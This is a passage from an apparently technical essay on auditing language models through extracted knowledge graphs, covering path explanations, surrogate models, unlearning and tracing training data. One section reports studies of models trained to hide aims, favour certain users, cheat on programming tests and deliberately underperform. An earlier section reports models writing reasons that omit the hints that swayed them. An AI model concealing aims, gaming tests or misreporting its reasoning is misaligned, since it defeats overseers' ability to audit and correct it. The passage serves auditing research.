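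Explanations that help people make better decisions can be unfaithful too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlighted text would not show how it made its predictions.

### How far a few steps reach

A path between question and answer is weak evidence when such paths are common. In the graph that Hu and colleagues built from GPT-4.1, 59 million triples have an entity as their object, which is about ten links for each of the 6.1 million entities. At that average, three steps from a node can reach 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 nodes, and six steps can reach a million, about a sixth of the graph. The true numbers are lower because many routes lead to the same nodes.

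If the links were random, the average number of paths with n steps between two given entities would be:

expected paths = 10ⁿ / 6,100,000

This gives 0.16 paths with six steps, 1.6 with seven and 16 with eight. A search that can follow arrows in both directions has about 19 links available at each node, which gives about eight paths with six steps.

Real links are not random, but the estimate may still be roughly right. *Wikipedias*, a study of the links between articles in several languages, found that the average distance between two articles was close to ln N / ln k, the value for a random network with N nodes and k links per node. For the GPT-4.1 graph, with links counted in both directions, the formula gives about five steps, so a path of five or six steps between two unrelated entities would be ordinary.

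Shorter paths are better evidence, since following the arrows for three steps reaches at most one node in 6,000. But the wrong answers a model is likely to give are not random nodes. If the model had answered "Springfield" to the question about Dallas, a search could still have found a three-step path from Dallas to the United States to Illinois to Springfield. Well-connected nodes such as the United States create short paths between many other nodes.

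Long paths are also likely to contain mistakes. If 75.5 per cent of triples are true, as in the web check of the GPT-4.1 graph, and errors are independent, all the triples on a path are true 43 per cent of the time for three steps and 19 per cent for six. *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections* (2019) proves that even moderate noise in a graph, such as ambiguous names and missing or false links, makes it impossible to tell reliably whether two concepts are really connected once they are far enough apart. That distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts.

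### Paths to other answers

Anyone who explains an answer with a path should therefore also use the same search rules to look for paths to answers the model did not give. In a multiple-choice test, these alternatives are the other options. For other questions, they can be entities of the same type, such as other state capitals. Suppose a search finds a path to the model's answer for 90 of 100 questions and to a randomly chosen alternative for 80. Finding a path is then very weak evidence about why the model chose its answer.

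Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a similar objection to heat maps that show which parts of an image a model relied on. For a picture of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Showing only the map for the correct label would have made the method look much more informative than it was.

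Questions about real text have the same problem. In *Exploiting Explicit Paths for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension*, Kundu, Khot and colleagues (2018) describe a question asking which record label released the song "Always Breaking My Heart". Paths through the singer, Belinda Carlisle, lead to the right answer, Chrysalis Records, but also to the EMI Group, a wrong option that the same passage mentions as the label's owner. Always choosing the option with the most paths would answer only 18.5 per cent of the questions in their development set correctly, compared with 67.4 per cent for their model, PathNet.

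They also looked at 50 questions that PathNet answered correctly and judged whether each path contained relations that really lead to the answer, which would make it a sensible explanation. Sixty-six per cent of the model's three top-ranked paths did, but so did 46 per cent of paths picked at random from those leading to the right answer.

*Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) deliberately produces convincing paths to wrong answers to write harder medical exam questions. Its search starts from the entities in a question, avoids the correct answer, and at each step favours nodes close in meaning to the question and answer.

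Several paths can also lead to the right answer. *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) notes that searching for every path from question to answer often yields "spurious paths", which exist in the graph but have no logical connection to the question. Taking the shortest path doesn't solve this. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (2025) gives the example of a question about rocket engines that burn liquid oxygen and have a chamber pressure below a certain value. The shortest path links liquid oxygen to an engine but leaves out the pressure.

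Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward on Path*, measured how often such ambiguity matters. They took questions for which at least two paths reached a correct answer, and ranked the paths by how well the entities they led to matched the full set of correct answers. The top-ranked path was the one the question called for in 71.3 per cent of cases on a dataset of fairly simple questions, but in only 22.2 per cent on a dataset of more complex ones. A scoring model that also considered the question raised these figures to 90.2 and 71.8 per cent. These figures measure how often the chosen path fits the meaning of the question, and a language model may have reached its answer in some other way.

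### Readable substitutes for a network

Explaining a network with something simpler is much older than language models. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which imitates a neural network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that end in a prediction. TREPAN never looks inside the network. It works as follows:

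1. Have the network label all the training examples.
2. Choose a test that separates the labels well, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold. If there are fewer than 1,000 examples at that point in the tree, make up more and have the network label them.
3. Extend the tree where this could most improve its agreement with the network.
4. Stop at 15 tests, or when nearly all the examples at each end point have the same label.

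For step 3, TREPAN scores each node by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. If 40 per cent of cases reach a node and the two disagree on 10 per cent of them, the node scores 0.04. If 10 per cent of cases reach another node and the two disagree on 50 per cent of them, that node scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first.

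On four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes, the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7 to 95.9 per cent of new cases. A tree is more informative than a path found after the prediction because the tree predicts what the network will do and can be wrong, whereas the path search starts from the network's answer.

But even perfect agreement on outputs doesn't show that the substitute works like the original. Suppose a network diagnoses heart disease from blood pressure, and a tree does it from age. If everyone over 60 in the test data has high blood pressure and nobody else does, the two will give the same diagnosis for every test patient, but different diagnoses for a 40-year-old with high blood pressure.

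Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple substitute model that used race to COMPAS's predictions, and alleged that COMPAS also depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

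Some researchers nevertheless treat matching outputs as faithfulness. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) trained 8,922 substitutes, one for each medical code that a model could assign, and judged their faithfulness by how closely their outputs matched the model's. This judgment relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The assumption can fail, as it does for the patients in the example above.

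Tests on unfamiliar data can reveal some of these differences. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared trained models with simplified versions of them. The two behaved similarly on familiar kinds of data but less so on new kinds, such as programming languages absent from the training data. The originals often handled new data better than the simplified versions suggested.

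The transcoders used to build attribution graphs are also substitutes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that researchers who find no mechanism for deception in such a substitute can't conclude that the original model is safe.

### Whether explanations must be wrong

Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the original model, and nobody would need both. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and users don't know which cases those are. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should use models simple enough to understand directly.

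This argument is strong where a simple model performs well enough. For example, a rule list using only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. But Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful variables like these, and an auditor usually can't replace a language model with a rule list.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that any explanation loses information, but conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation could be faithful enough for some tasks or kinds of question but not others. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) replies to Rudin that scientists routinely use theories containing deliberate distortions, so strict truth can't be the standard. The task is then to separate useful simplifications from deceptive explanations.

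An approximate account can also be valuable for what it predicts. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the predictions of small models can correlate highly with those of much larger ones, even on tests where the small models do no better than guessing. This shows that a crude substitute can be informative about a better model, though the finding isn't directly about explanations.

For an audit, the most useful prediction is often where a model will fail. The invented model described earlier places Alton, where Miles Davis was born, in Missouri. That triple leaves out nearly everything about how the model works, but an auditor can use it to predict wrong answers to questions about the capital, governor or largest city of the state where Davis was born. If those errors occur, the auditor has some reason to trust the triple as an explanation. Otherwise, the auditor can drop it.

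### Testing a path

A path offered as an explanation is fairly easy to test when the model takes a graph as input. *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) tests whether a path is necessary by removing its edges and checking whether the model becomes less confident. It tests whether the path is sufficient by keeping only the edges in the explanation and checking whether the prediction stays about the same.

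Removing an edge from an extracted graph has no effect on the language model it came from, so the tester has to change the fact inside the model. The tester can edit the weights, for example with ROME, or replace hidden states or features, as in the experiment that exchanged Texas for California. The tester should then do the same with random edges of a similar kind, because almost any intervention disturbs a model a little.

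In an invented example, two models answer "Springfield" when asked for the capital of the state where Miles Davis was born. Both hold the three triples that link Davis to Alton, Alton to Illinois, and Illinois to Springfield, so the same explanation fits both. A tester edits each model to place Alton in Missouri, then makes 20 other edits, one at a time, that each move a town other than Alton to a different state. Robert Wadlow was also born in Alton, so if a model uses this path, the Alton edit should change its answers for both Davis and Wadlow.

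| Check | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Missouri" as Alton's state after the edit | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "Springfield" for Davis before the edit | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "Springfield" for Davis after the edit | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Largest fall in that probability after any of the 20 other edits | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Top answer for Davis after the edit | Jefferson City | Springfield |
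| Top answer for Wadlow after the edit | Jefferson City | Springfield |

The path passes the test for model A. The Alton edit lowered the probability of "Springfield" by 0.72, far more than any of the other 20 edits did, and the new answers are the ones the path predicts. If the Alton edit were no different from the others, the chance of it having the largest effect would be 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. The change to "Jefferson City" is even stronger evidence, because an edit that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of Missouri.

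After the edit, model B placed Alton in Missouri, but the probability of "Springfield" fell by only 0.03, which is within the range of the other edits. The model may have memorised the answer, or the edit may have missed the route that the model uses. The result doesn't support the path as an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the model never uses the path.

Sufficiency is harder to test because nobody can remove everything from a language model except one path. A tester can ask for the capital of an unnamed person's home state and insert a hidden state for Illinois. If the model answers "Springfield", the last edge, from Illinois to Springfield, is enough to produce the answer once the model has reached Illinois. The test doesn't show that the model reached Illinois from Miles Davis.

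A tester without access to the model's weights can still check whether the path predicts the model's answers to changed questions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an established test in which people see the input and the explanation, then predict the model's output. This is too easy when the explanation is a path, because the path's last node is the answer. The test needs new questions that share some of the path's edges, preferably questions the model gets wrong.

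### Graphs that decide the answer

Another approach is to build a system that uses the graph to help determine the answer. REFLEX, the system in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), collects a language model's beliefs in a graph and uses a separate program to find a consistent set among them. It bases its answer on that set, even if the language model alone would have answered differently. The graph faithfully explains how the whole system reached its answer. The paper makes no claim about the reasoning inside the language model, so the graph would be of little help in auditing that model on its own.

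PathNet also uses paths to make its predictions. It scores each path, then adds up the scores of all paths leading to an option to get that option's probability. Each path's contribution is known exactly, but the path can still be hard to understand. For a question about what happens when someone pushes a bicycle's pedals, the best path went from "bicycle" to "pedal" to "bike". This path doesn't give a meaningful reason for the answer, and Kundu and colleagues explain that the model could get the relevant information from the full passages instead.

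Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing even models that are supposed to explain themselves. Researchers widely regarded attention weights as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that.

### Reasons that a model writes

A language model can also write its own explanation, which may look like a path in a graph. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that such explanations can leave out what influenced the answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions in biased prompts. In some prompts, the correct option in every worked example was A, and in others the user suggested a wrong answer. Both biases pushed the models towards wrong answers, and the suggestions lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote reasons for their wrong answers but hardly ever mentioned the bias.

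In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason in writing before they answer. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, so most of the written explanations left out something that had changed the answer.

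The problem arises with the ordinary content of a question as well as with artificial hints. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measured which concepts in a question most affected a model's answer and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned them. It found plausible but unfaithful explanations in tests on three models and two sets of questions.

Written reasoning can still help a model reach its answer. In *Intention Collapse*, a study of three small models, Vera (2026) found that prompting them to think step by step raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 47.3 per cent, although it lowered accuracy on one of the three tests. Models are also much better at answering questions that combine several facts when they can write out the steps. A model that needs the written steps is probably using them, but one that can answer without them may write something unrelated to how it found the answer. Such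 unrelated explanations may become more common as newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, get better at answering without written steps.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how faithful written reasoning is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that they rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

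### Scoring written reasoning against a graph

One test compares a model's written reasoning steps with a knowledge graph. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, had six models write out their steps for 3,234 questions. A program matched each step to the most similar triple in Freebase, a large public graph. Reasoning counted as "faithful" if every step matched a triple closely enough, each step followed from the one before, and the last led to the correct answer.

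The models scored higher on answers than on reasoning, by an average of 15.8 points on one set of questions and 16.4 on the other. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because reasoning counts only if the answer is also correct. The reasoning score also drops when true steps are missing from Freebase. The paper also reports that the gap grows with model size. That roughly fits the second set of questions, but on the first, the largest model had one of the smallest gaps, at 12.7 points.

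The bigger problem is that this test measures whether the steps are true and coherent, not whether the model used them. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers to judge faithfulness for this reason. The test can be wrong in both directions:

| Written reasoning | How the model got its answer | Match with Freebase | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis was born in Alton, which is in Missouri, so the answer is Jefferson City | It used the false triple about Alton | No | Yes |
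| Davis was born in Alton, which is in Illinois, so the answer is Springfield | It had memorised the answer | Yes | No |

A newer method, *KG-TRACES* (2025), has models label each step as either taken from a supplied graph or inferred. A second model then judges whether the supplied paths support each claim. This check can catch a model that cites the graph for something the graph doesn't contain. But a claim can match a supplied path even if the model would have written it without that path.

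Scores like these still help find false statements in written reasoning. To test whether the answer depends on a step, an auditor can change the step and let the model continue from there. If changing "Illinois" to "Missouri" changes the answer from "Springfield" to "Jefferson City", the model is using that step. The answer might also depend on something the model never wrote down, such as a hint in the prompt, so the auditor has to vary the prompt as well.

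## What an audit can conclude from an extracted graph

If an extracted graph contains the triple (Alton, lies in the state, Missouri), an auditor has some reason to think the model has learned this falsehood. The auditor can conclude very little from a graph that contains nothing about Alton. To find out where the falsehood came from, or whether the model is hiding something, the auditor needs evidence from outside the graph.

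### Whether the model has learned a fact

An elicited triple shows only that the model can produce a statement. The statement may be a guess rather than a belief, so the auditor should repeat the question, reword it, and ask it about invented subjects.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) offer a practical standard for judging whether a model knows a fact without access to its weights. They asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they asked for the object in two wordings and for the subject in two others. Each model answered every question eight times, and it counted as knowing a fact if more than half of its answers to each of the four questions were correct.

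They also used an easier test, in which the model received the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and had to complete the statement or answer a question about it. If the model usually succeeded at either task, they counted the fact as encoded. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, that share fell to 11 or 12 per cent.

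An auditor can test for a false belief by counting the answers that agree with the extracted triple, rather than the answers that are correct. The reversed questions work only if the object matches a single subject. For example, "Which town is in Missouri?" has too many answers to be useful.

Reversed questions, which ask for a fact's subject instead of its object, were harder when models had to produce the answer. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts when asked for the object and 74 per cent when asked for the subject. In multiple-choice questions, the reversed form was no harder. GPT-4.1 may therefore recognise the reverse of some marriages that its graph records in only one direction, and an auditor should offer it names to choose from before concluding that it doesn't.

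Calderon and colleagues found that wording had no significant effect on the models' overall scores. Rewording is still worthwhile, because two wordings can have the same average score but produce different answers about a particular fact.

### Whether a fact is absent

A missing triple does not show that the model lacks the fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model can pick out internally but rarely or never outputs. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones:

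K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the answer itself or of "True" in reply to a prompt about whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe that estimates whether an answer is correct from the model's hidden state for the question and answer. The team trained the probe on separate questions.

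They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the true answer if it had not come up. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma 2 confused the two:

| Answer | Correct | Output probability | Probe score |
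|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four incorrect ones makes eight pairs. K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. By output probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. By probe score, both rank above all four, so K is 1. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

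The probe outperformed every external score for all three models and all four relations. Its K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best external score's, 57 per cent higher for Gemma and 14 per cent higher for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 per cent under a stricter definition, which also required that the model had produced no other correct wording.

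The probe can only rank answers that someone supplies, so it can help an auditor check whether a model holds a particular dangerous fact, but it can't list the facts that a graph has missed. The auditor should also add plausible wrong answers that the model never produced, to see how often one of them ranks first by chance. Calderon and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for such hidden facts: the model could output them in a different context. Under either explanation, a triple's absence from the graph is only weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

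#### What a failed search is worth

Repeated sampling can put an upper bound on the probability that a model gives a particular answer to a prompt. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will be missing from 1,000 samples 37 per cent of the time. After 1,000 samples without the answer, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 0.3 per cent. A service that received the same prompt a million times could still output the answer up to about 3,000 times, and a different prompt might produce it on the first try.

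An auditor can also measure how often the extraction method misses facts that the model has learned. Suppose the method recovers 70 of 100 facts that the model passed the easier test on, and the auditor thinks it equally likely that the model has or hasn't learned fact X. If X is missing from the graph, the probability that the model has learned it is:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.23

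This assumes that the method never produces X if the model hasn't learned it, and that X is as easy to recover as the 100 test facts. The second assumption often fails for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from popular pages. But it recalled only 63.3 per cent of the encoded facts from the rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6 per cent of those from the popular ones. The test facts should therefore be about as obscure as X.

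### Whether a deleted fact is gone

Developers sometimes use a process called unlearning to try to make a model forget a fact, for example because it is private or dangerous. An auditor who asks only about the deleted fact may miss other facts from which it can be deduced. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) say that a method has deeply unlearned a fact only if the fact no longer follows from those the model retains.

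Their example concerns an invented family. With three more facts added, the graph is:

1. (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross)
2. (Wyatt Ross, mother, Camila Flores)
3. (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)
4. (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)
5. (Camila Flores, job, banker)
6. (Wyatt Ross, birthplace, Ohio)

Suppose a developer wants to delete fact 1, and only two rules apply. The first is that a person is their mother's child. The second is that if a woman's husband is someone's father, that person is her child. The second rule fails for stepchildren, but it is a reasonable guess. Fact 1 follows from fact 2 by the first rule, and from facts 3 and 4 together by the second. The developer must therefore delete facts 1 and 2 and either 3 or 4.

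If an unlearning method deletes facts 1, 2 and 5, it has deleted two of the three necessary facts, so its recall is 2/3. It has kept two of the three facts it should have kept, so its accuracy is also 2/3. The model no longer produces the target when asked, but anyone who gets facts 3 and 4 from it can work out the target.

Wu and colleagues trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then tried to delete 55 of the relationships, one at a time. They used 48 rules to check what followed from the remaining facts. None of the four unlearning methods reached 80 per cent for both recall and accuracy on any model. When accuracy had to stay at 80 per cent or more, the best average recall was 75 per cent. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the target, could remove just the target with little damage to other facts, so it would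 have looked successful if only the target had been tested.

The same problem affects facts about the real world. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), unlearning made a model much less certain that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto, with entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rising from 0.41 to 1.21. But the model remained fairly certain that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.73) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (entropy 0.36).

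The remaining facts still matter if the aim is to keep a secret, because a user can combine them even if the model fails to.

Checking whether a fact has been deleted from a model is one of the better uses of an extracted graph, because the graph lists paths that lead to that fact. The paths should consist of facts the model has learned. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) builds a graph from the Harry Potter books and keeps only the facts that the model answers correctly and with enough confidence. *GONE* (2026) tests chains of facts in a similar way and also checks that unrelated facts nearby survive. The likely error is to conclude that a fact is gone when it isn't, since the graph may be missing a path to it, or the fact may still be readable from the model's hidden states.

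### Where a fact came from

To find where a model learned a falsehood, an auditor needs the training data, which developers rarely publish. Even with the data, finding a passage that states the falsehood doesn't show that the model learned it there.

#### Matching the words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that compares an answer with the complete training data of OLMo models, which for the largest is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It works as follows:

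1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long or contain rare words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each.
4. Rank the documents by how many important words they share with the prompt and the answer.

OLMoTrace sorts the training data in advance so that it can find exact matches quickly, and it takes about 4.5 seconds on an average answer. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data and linked to the original web page. The match proves that the words were in the data, but the OLMoTrace team warns against treating it as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true. The tool can also miss a passage that states the same fact in other words.

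#### Estimating influence

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared two ways to search 365 million training passages for the source of a fact. BM25, a standard search method, looks for passages that share important words with the fact. Their own method, TrackStar, compares gradients. A text's gradient describes how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on that text. If a passage and a fact have similar gradients, training on the passage should also make the fact more probable. Leaving out several corrections, the score is:

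influence = cosine of the angle between the passage's gradient and the fact's gradient

They tested both methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 5,415 facts. The first measure in the table is 1 for a fact if the top passage states it, 1/2 if the second passage is the first to do so, and so on. For the second measure, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

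| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Finds passages that state the fact | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Rise in probability after one training step | 0.83 points | 2.11 points |

The passages that stated the fact were thus often not the ones that affected the model most. One reason is that a passage can help the model guess a fact without stating it. When the model predicted that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia and picked its capital. In another case, a passage said that a poet was born in Amsterdam, which made Dutch a good guess for his native language.

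The extra training step measures what a passage would do to the finished model, which may differ from what it did during training. If the model learned a common fact early in training, another passage stating it will hardly change the model, even if such passages originally taught it the fact. Some results are also just noise, such as the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit, which was an announcement for a podcast about comics and films.

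#### Removing the text and training again

The most direct test is to remove the suspected source and retrain the model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) did this with small models trained on Wikipedia. It removed sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare. On 3,221 facts, accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The models chose from a list of possible answers, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from guesses based on related text. The filter may also have missed some names.

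They also examined the ten sentences that an influence method ranked highest for each fact the model learned only when trained with the removed text. Of these sentences, 19 per cent contained both entities and 66 per cent contained one. An auditor who treated the top-ranked sentence as the source would therefore usually cite one that doesn't state the fact.

Retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive for most audits. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) propose returning to a saved snapshot of the model, changing the relevant documents in the next batch of training data, and repeating only that part of the training. Their experiments support a link between what a model learns and which words appear together in its training data, but the documents they identified did not fully explain what the model learned. A model may also learn a fact from text in another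 language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) examines this possibility with English and Persian.

A more distant option is to design models that are easier to trace. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (*Prototype Language Models*, 2026) built models with up to 1.6 billion parameters that base each prediction partly on a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. This can't help an auditor with a model already trained in the usual way.

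Most audits can safely conclude only that the model's training data contained a statement. To claim that the model learned a fact from a particular group of passages, an auditor needs to show that the model does not learn that fact when retrained without them.

### Whether the model has a hidden aim or rule

Triples suit statements about the world, but models mostly don't store their aims, skills and habits as such statements. A skill shows in how well the model performs a task, and an aim shows in its choices across many situations. Conditional behaviour appears only when something triggers it. For example, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes models trained to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. A crawl for facts about cities and musicians would never trigger this behaviour. An auditor could write (the model,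 favours, Anthropic researchers), but that triple would summarise the results of other tests.

Researchers study how to find hidden aims by planting one in a model and having others look for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the behaviour. The fourth team, which had access to neither the weights nor the training data, did not. In another exercise that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that access to a model's inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests.

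Sheshadri and colleagues made such exercises repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 using four combinations of training methods, producing 56 models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it in a fictitious model, PRISM-4, and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

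With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which automatically wrote varied text for the model to continue without the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Two similar tools, which had the model write the user's messages or forced the first words of its answer, reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

Tools that read or changed hidden states gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with stronger training against confessing, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Results also depended on the behaviour:

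| Successes in 16 attempts | Scepticism about AI regulation | Only positive feedback for Anthropic researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1 | Rarely found |
| Sparse autoencoders | 8 | No improvement |
| Activation oracles | 14 | No improvement |
| Best automated prompting tool | 15 | 15 |

These figures come from models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing.

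Finding a clue was often easier than interpreting it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have done better. However, the planted behaviours may have been easier to find than those that arise during normal training, because narrow extra training tends to leave clear traces.

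None of the tools was a knowledge graph, but the results suggest where one might help. The models that had learned from documents were easier to audit, perhaps because they stored the behaviour partly as facts about PRISM-4. A crawl starting from that name might produce some of those facts. A model that learned only from examples may have no such facts to extract. An auditor can therefore use a graph to find suspicious topics, but shouldn't treat the absence of such topics as evidence that the model has no hidden aim.

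### What different kinds of access allow

Each row of this table includes the methods in the rows above it:

| Access | Additional methods | Additional conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Crawls, rewording, multiple choice | What the model outputs, and how consistently |
| Weights | Probes, linear maps, decoders, features, edits | What hidden states contain, and what an answer depends on |
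| Training data | Text matching, influence estimates | What the model could have learned from |
| Snapshots and computing power for retraining | Removing or changing text | Whether the model needed that text |

Elicitation alone can extract a large graph from a closed model, as the crawl of GPT-4.1 did. Ghosh and colleagues treat the 1.2 million people in that graph as a lower bound on how many people the model has data about. But this is right only if every entry is a different real person, so an auditor would first have to subtract an estimated number of duplicates and invented people.

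Services also differ in how much control they give users over prompts and answers. A service may not let users choose the first words of an answer or have the model continue text outside the chat format, although the most successful tools in *AuditBench* used these methods. An outside auditor should ask for these options even if the developer won't share the weights.

### A combined protocol

An audit that combines these methods could proceed as follows:

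1. **Define the question.** Choose the topic, languages, prompts and pass marks before looking at any results.
2. **Prepare controls.** Collect 100 facts that the model has passed the easier test on and that are about as obscure as the facts of interest. Add 100 invented subjects.
3. **Crawl the topic several times.** Use at least two wordings of the prompt, with and without written reasoning, and save the original answers.
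4. **Retest the important triples.** Use new wordings, reversed questions where they make sense, and multiple choice. Discard a triple if the model gives the same object for invented subjects.
5. **Check the remaining triples against outside sources.** Keep the false ones.
6. **Look inside the model if possible.** Use probes or decoders with suitable controls, and change a fact inside the model to test whether an answer depends on it.
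7. **Test deletions through their neighbours.** List the paths to each deleted fact and ask about every fact on them.
8. **Search for hidden aims separately.** Vary the situation, the supposed user and the format of the prompt.

The auditor also needs a rule for when to stop crawling. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating unseen species is useful here:

chance that the next triple is new ≈ (triples found in exactly one run) / (total triples, counting repeats)

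If ten runs produce 20,000 triples in total and 800 of them appear in only one run, the estimated chance that the next triple will be new is about 4 per cent. The auditor might stop once this estimate stays below 5 per cent for two runs in a row. The ten crawls about ancient Babylon would not have met this standard, because their totals imply that at least 9 per cent of the triples they produced appeared in only one run.

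This rule shows when the same prompts have stopped finding much that is new, but other prompts might still find more. A search for one dangerous fact needs a different rule. The auditor can stop once the model reliably produces the fact, or after a preset number of attempts if it never does.

The final report should state what the audit covered, so that readers can judge what a missing triple means. For an invented audit of a model's knowledge of medicines, the statement might read:

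> Twelve crawls in English produced 4,200 triples that the model repeated when we reworded the prompts. The same method recovered 81 of 100 comparable facts that the model had learned. We estimate a 4 per cent chance that the next triple from another crawl would be new. We did not test other languages or look for conditional behaviour.
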